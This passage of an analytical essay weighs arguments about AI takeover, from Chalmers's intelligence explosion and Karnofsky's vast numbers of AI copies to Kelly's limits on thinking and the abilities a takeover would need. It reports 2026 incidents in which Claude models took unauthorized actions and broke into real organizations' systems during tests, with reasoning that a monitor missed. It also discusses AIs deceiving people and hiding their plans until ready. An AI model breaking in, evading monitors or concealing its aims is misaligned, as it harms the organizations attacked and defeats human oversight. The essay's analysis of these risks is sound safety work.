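- There is a capacity *G* that amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it can build systems with proportionately more of it.
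- People can build a system with more *G* than they have.
- There is another capacity, *H*, that people care about and that keeps rising if *G* rises far enough.

For example, *G* might be programming ability and *H* some kind of reasoning. If people write a program that programs better than they do, that program can write an even better one, and reasoning improves along with programming ability.

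To make this exact, let *G*′(*x*) be the highest value of *G* that system *x* can give to something it builds. Chalmers requires that whenever system *a* has more *G* than system *b*,

*G*′(*a*) / *G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*) / *G*(*b*).

A system with 10% more *G* than its makers can then build systems with at least 10% more *G* than it has. If the first machine has δ times as much *G* as the people who made it, after *n* generations *G* is at least δ^*n* times the human level. With δ = 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes at most 49 generations, since log 100 / log 1.1 ≈ 48.3.

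Chalmers says that this assumption of proportional returns is the most crucial one. Suppose a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total is

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21,

so *G* never gets more than about 21% above the human level. He replies that small differences in design ability seem to matter a great deal among people, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of the kind. But Turing built on other people's work, and one comparison between people says little about whether returns would stay proportional for 49 generations.

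The assumption also depends on units. Chalmers points out that if the argument works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, such as its logarithm. If a capacity doubles with every generation, its logarithm rises by the same amount each time. Lewis raised the same difficulty about measuring AI progress. Chalmers's argument therefore doesn't need a scale of intelligence, but it still needs a meaningful scale of programming ability. The danger depends less on units, because changing how we measure a machine's skill doesn't change whether it can break into a bank.

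It is harder to show that *H* would rise with *G*. Chalmers lists capacities people care about, such as doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world and being happy, and treats it as an open question which of them would rise with *G*. An explosion in programming ability might leave the others unchanged. He argues that this is less likely because *G* need only go along with the ability to *build* systems that have *H*. A brilliant programmer who is bad at diplomacy might still write a program that is good at it. This would work even in Epoch AI's contingent world, where abilities are independent. But a human or machine would have to want the result, and Chalmers thinks that a lack of motivation, or active prevention, is what would most likely stop an explosion.

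### Chimpanzees and calculators

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, answers Kelly in *Human Compatible* (2019). He accepts much of Kelly's premise. He thinks it makes no sense to call either Google's search engine or AlphaGo more intelligent than the other, and he doubts that machine intelligence will ever strictly fit a linear scale. He mentions the reply that a machine could exceed people on every relevant dimension, but he calls this a rather strong assumption and says he can refute Kelly without it.

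Russell offers chimpanzees as a counterexample. He writes that they probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's argument, people would therefore not be smarter than chimpanzees, and "smarter than a chimpanzee" would be a meaningless concept. Russell calls this "cold comfort to the chimpanzees", which survive only because people allow it.

Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, a post about Russell's book on his blog Slate Star Codex, concludes from the chimpanzee example that for all practical purposes it is meaningful to call people smarter than chimpanzees. The example supports a stronger claim, that chimpanzees would be at our mercy even if "smarter" meant nothing, because their situation depends on what people can do to them and not on how anyone defines intelligence. The argument doesn't depend on the detail about digits either, since the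 squirrels that Kelly says remember acorns better than people do are just as much at our mercy.

The comparison shows that one species can have power over another without dominating it on every dimension. Russell touches on which dimensions bring power in a list of bad arguments he attributes to well-known AI researchers. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so superhuman AI is nothing to worry about. Russell answers that skill at arithmetic doesn't equip a machine to take over. A chimpanzee's memory for digits and a calculator's speed are real advantages that bring very little power, whereas language, planning and cooperation have brought people a great deal. Because cooperation is one source of people's power, the comparison with chimpanzees is better evidence about a large group of able machines than about a single one.

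### Hundreds of millions of copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) considers such a group without assuming that its members are smarter than people. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so its developers could use the computers that trained it to run an enormous number of copies.

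Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, choosing values that fit an AI arriving around 2036. Training takes 10^30 operations, and each copy needs 10^14 operations a second. The same computing could therefore pay for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

of work, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies working for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces with their reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky regards this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it.

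The number of copies is a ratio of two rough estimates. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be about 30 million, which is still more than the number of soldiers in any army.

Karnofsky considers the objection that people could switch off the servers. He thinks the AI copies could recruit human allies through deception, threats or honest bargains, and use them to obtain servers that nobody else controls. He also doubts that a balance of power among many owners of AI would help if the AIs were willing to coordinate. But he assumes this willingness from the start, supposing that "for some weird reason" AIs try together to overthrow humanity. He leaves their motives for later essays, so his argument supports only the claim that ability brings power.

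Even a human-level AI is harder to build than it sounds, because it has to match people at everything a remote worker does. The uneven systems of 2026 are well above that level at some tasks and below it at others. Running 300 million copies of one system doesn't give it the range of 300 million people, among whom somebody is good at almost anything. The copies all lack the same abilities, unless they can build a different system that has them.

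| Version | What the machines need | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Felten | A lead on every dimension | Whether machines will ever have it |
| Chalmers | A lead in one self-amplifying capacity | Whether returns stay proportional, and what else rises with it |
| Russell | A lead on the dimensions that bring power | Which dimensions those are |
| Karnofsky | Human-level ability at remote work, in huge numbers | Why the copies would act together |

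Nobody needs a single ranking of all minds to make any of these four arguments.

### A measure of steering

Yudkowsky proposed a way to put a number on steering itself. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, a blog post from 2008, he ranks all the possible outcomes by how much an agent prefers them, then asks what fraction, *p*, are at least as good as the one it achieved. The smaller the fraction, the more the agent has accomplished:

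optimization power = log₂(1/*p*) bits.

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, an agent that gets the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because that outcome is in the top quarter. An outcome in the top one-millionth scores about 20 bits, since 2^20 is about one million.

Each agent's number measures an outcome relative to a goal and a setting, and it can be a very poor guide to how clever the agent is. It therefore doesn't contradict Kelly's claim that intelligence has no single scale, though it may seem to because every agent gets a number in the same unit.

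| Agent and goal | Score |
|---|---|
| A superhuman AI that wants one coin not to land heads, and destroys the coin to make sure | About 1 bit |
| A person who steers 1,000 cells of rule 30's center column to black | 1,000 bits |
| A short program that has to output 10 million identical digits, each 0 or 1 | 9,999,999 bits |

The first and last cases come from commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power*. The AI scores about 1 bit because half of all coin tosses would have satisfied it anyway. The short program scores almost 10 million bits because only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible outputs meet its goal. The rule 30 score is based on treating all possible columns as equally likely, and anyone who can follow the simple steering procedure can get the same score.

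The setting matters as much as the goal. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observes that it is easy to get a taco in Berkeley and hard to get one in a desert. If a person making no special effort would get a taco one time in eight in Berkeley and one time in a million in the desert, then getting one counts as 3 bits of optimisation in Berkeley and about 20 in the desert. Another commenter imagines a village idiot who learns the password to a huge, abandoned bank account. He can now bring about things that Einstein couldn't, though nobody would call him more intelligent.

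Yudkowsky defines intelligence as *efficient* optimization across domains. When a commenter objected that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals, he replied that he doesn't equate intelligence with bits in an arbitrary domain. To turn this definition into a scale, he would have to decide which domains count, how much each counts and how to account for the resources used, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's problem of weights applies here too.

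Bits don't measure danger either. In Yudkowsky's own example, one switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it takes a single bit. A chess program can score many more bits without hurting anyone. An agent is dangerous because of the outcomes it can reach, which may depend more on access than on intelligence, as the bank password shows.

### Break-ins during tests in 2026

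*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four incidents from that year in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skill. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had reported three of the incidents in July after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It later found the fourth, and a search of about 481 million records turned up no others as serious.

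At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it also blamed the models. It said they had recklessly continued with their task even when this could do harm, and that their reasoning had been biased toward concluding that nothing around them was real. One model spent a long time testing its surroundings and concluded it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped its attack when it realized its mistake. Another attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target in its exercise.

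These models did work that normally takes a skilled professional, but made errors of judgment that few professionals would make. There is no good way to rank them above or below people overall, and such a ranking made no difference to the organizations they broke into. Their poor judgment contributed to the harm, because a model with better judgment might have stopped sooner. It also made the harm harder to detect. When Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, the monitor missed the most serious incident because the reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated.

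The incidents don't show that such systems could take over. Each involved models working alone on their assigned task, and Anthropic found no coordination, no concealment and no goals beyond the task. The models were running without Anthropic's product safeguards, and the company believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four break-ins. This is Anthropic's account of its own models, though METR has agreed to investigate independently. A faulty connection can't explain every case, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude model took unauthorized actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

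Russell suggests that software might do harm with much less ability than this. The algorithms that choose posts on social media have no concept of people, yet they control much of what billions of users see. He fears that cleverer versions could gradually change what people want. The evidence that today's algorithms do this is mixed. Alexander's review cites studies that found YouTube's recommendations do not naturally tend to radicalize viewers.

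### Thinking and waiting

Kelly's fifth heresy is a better reply to these arguments than his first, because it doesn't depend on whether intelligence has one dimension or many. In the 2017 essay on The Technium, he uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could learn how cells age just by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them, because that takes experiments, and living cells can't be hurried. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real process only because they leave something out, and researchers still have to check them against the real process, which takes as long as it always did.

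A formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. Suppose a share *w* of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments, deliveries or construction, and the rest goes to thinking. If thinking becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

times as fast.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast | Thinking takes no time |
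|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

When waiting takes up most of the time, even instant thought doesn't double the speed of the project.

Medicine fits the top row. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and has tested it in patients, but late-stage drug trials usually take years. A smarter AI could not find out today how patients will be doing after many months on the drug.

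But the amount of waiting is fixed in the formula, whereas better thinking can reduce the number of experiments a project needs. For example, AI models can design new proteins, which a laboratory then tests to see whether they bind to their targets. Suppose one design in 10 works, compared with one in 1,000 from a cruder method. The laboratory would then need only a hundredth as many tests for each success. It would still have to test the designs to find out which ones work, as Kelly would expect, and a protein that binds its target is a long way from being a medicine.

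Both examples fit Kelly's more careful claim that AI would significantly accelerate discovery but not make it instant. He went too far in claiming that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would "know nothing new" without a collider, because people sometimes learn new things from old data. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and in 1915 Einstein explained the difference with a new theory of gravity. Kelly could answer that many physicists were convinced only after astronomers tested the theory during an eclipse in 1919. AI weather models also learned to make better forecasts from existing records.

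How much the limits of thinkism protect people therefore depends on what a hostile machine would have to wait for. A plan that required new kinds of weapons or factories would belong near the top of the table. Work done entirely on computers belongs near the bottom, and the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours. AI research falls in between. Kelly is right that inventing better minds takes experiments as well as thought, which counts against a sudden explosion like the one Chalmers describes. But these experiments mostly run on computers, so researchers wait for processors rather than for cells to grow.

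Delay also doesn't prevent a takeover if nobody knows one is coming. Karnofsky expects people to build most of what a hostile group of AIs would need, including servers and robots, because it would be profitable. The AIs would only have to behave well in the meantime. Delay helps people if they use it to find out the AIs' goals.

### Which abilities a takeover would need

Karnofsky summarizes six "cognitive superpowers" from Bostrom's book. A machine that had them could build better AI, hack computers, manipulate people, make money, outplan its opponents and develop advanced weapons. Karnofsky thinks machines with ordinary human skill would also be dangerous if there were enough copies of them.

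Whether one weakness would block a takeover depends on whether the machine could find a substitute for the missing ability. Suppose that success requires all six abilities, and that the machine has an independent 90% chance of managing each one. Its overall chance is 0.9^6, or about 53%. If its chance at one of them falls to 10%, its overall chance drops to about 6%. But if it also has an 80% chance of getting that ability some other way, such as by paying someone, it fails at that step only when both methods fail. Its chance there is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 82%, and its overall chance rises to about 48%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a good substitute can make an otherwise decisive weakness nearly irrelevant.

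A machine can work around many of its weaknesses. If it has no hands, it can hire people to do physical work, and it can buy most of the technical skills it lacks.

Authority is not on Bostrom's list, and it may be harder to get. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) remarks that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. In Patel's view, power comes mainly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to work together, and training an AI to write code gives it little of either. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and they helped it acquire an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink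 the world.

This is a good objection to the idea of a single, isolated AI genius, but it is weaker against Karnofsky's scenario of millions of AI workers. An AI may not need a politician's skill at winning trust if its owners give it authority as part of its job. A company that lets an AI run its accounts or warehouses has given it some power, and competition may push other companies to do the same. People can usually take this authority back, at least until they depend on the AI too much to do without it.

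Good judgment and secrecy are harder to buy than technical skill. A machine that wanted to overthrow people would have to know whether its plan was working, and anyone it asked for advice would learn that there was a plan. It would also have to avoid alarming mistakes for a long time. If each step of a plan had a 99% chance of going unnoticed, 100 independent steps would all go unnoticed only 37% of the time. The models in the 2026 incidents would have been bad at this, because they misjudged whether the world around them was real and did not try to hide what they did.

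Developers are trying to correct that kind of misjudgment because better judgment makes an AI with decent goals safer. When Anthropic simulated the circumstances of the most serious incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. If an AI had bad goals, though, better judgment would remove one of the main obstacles to a takeover.
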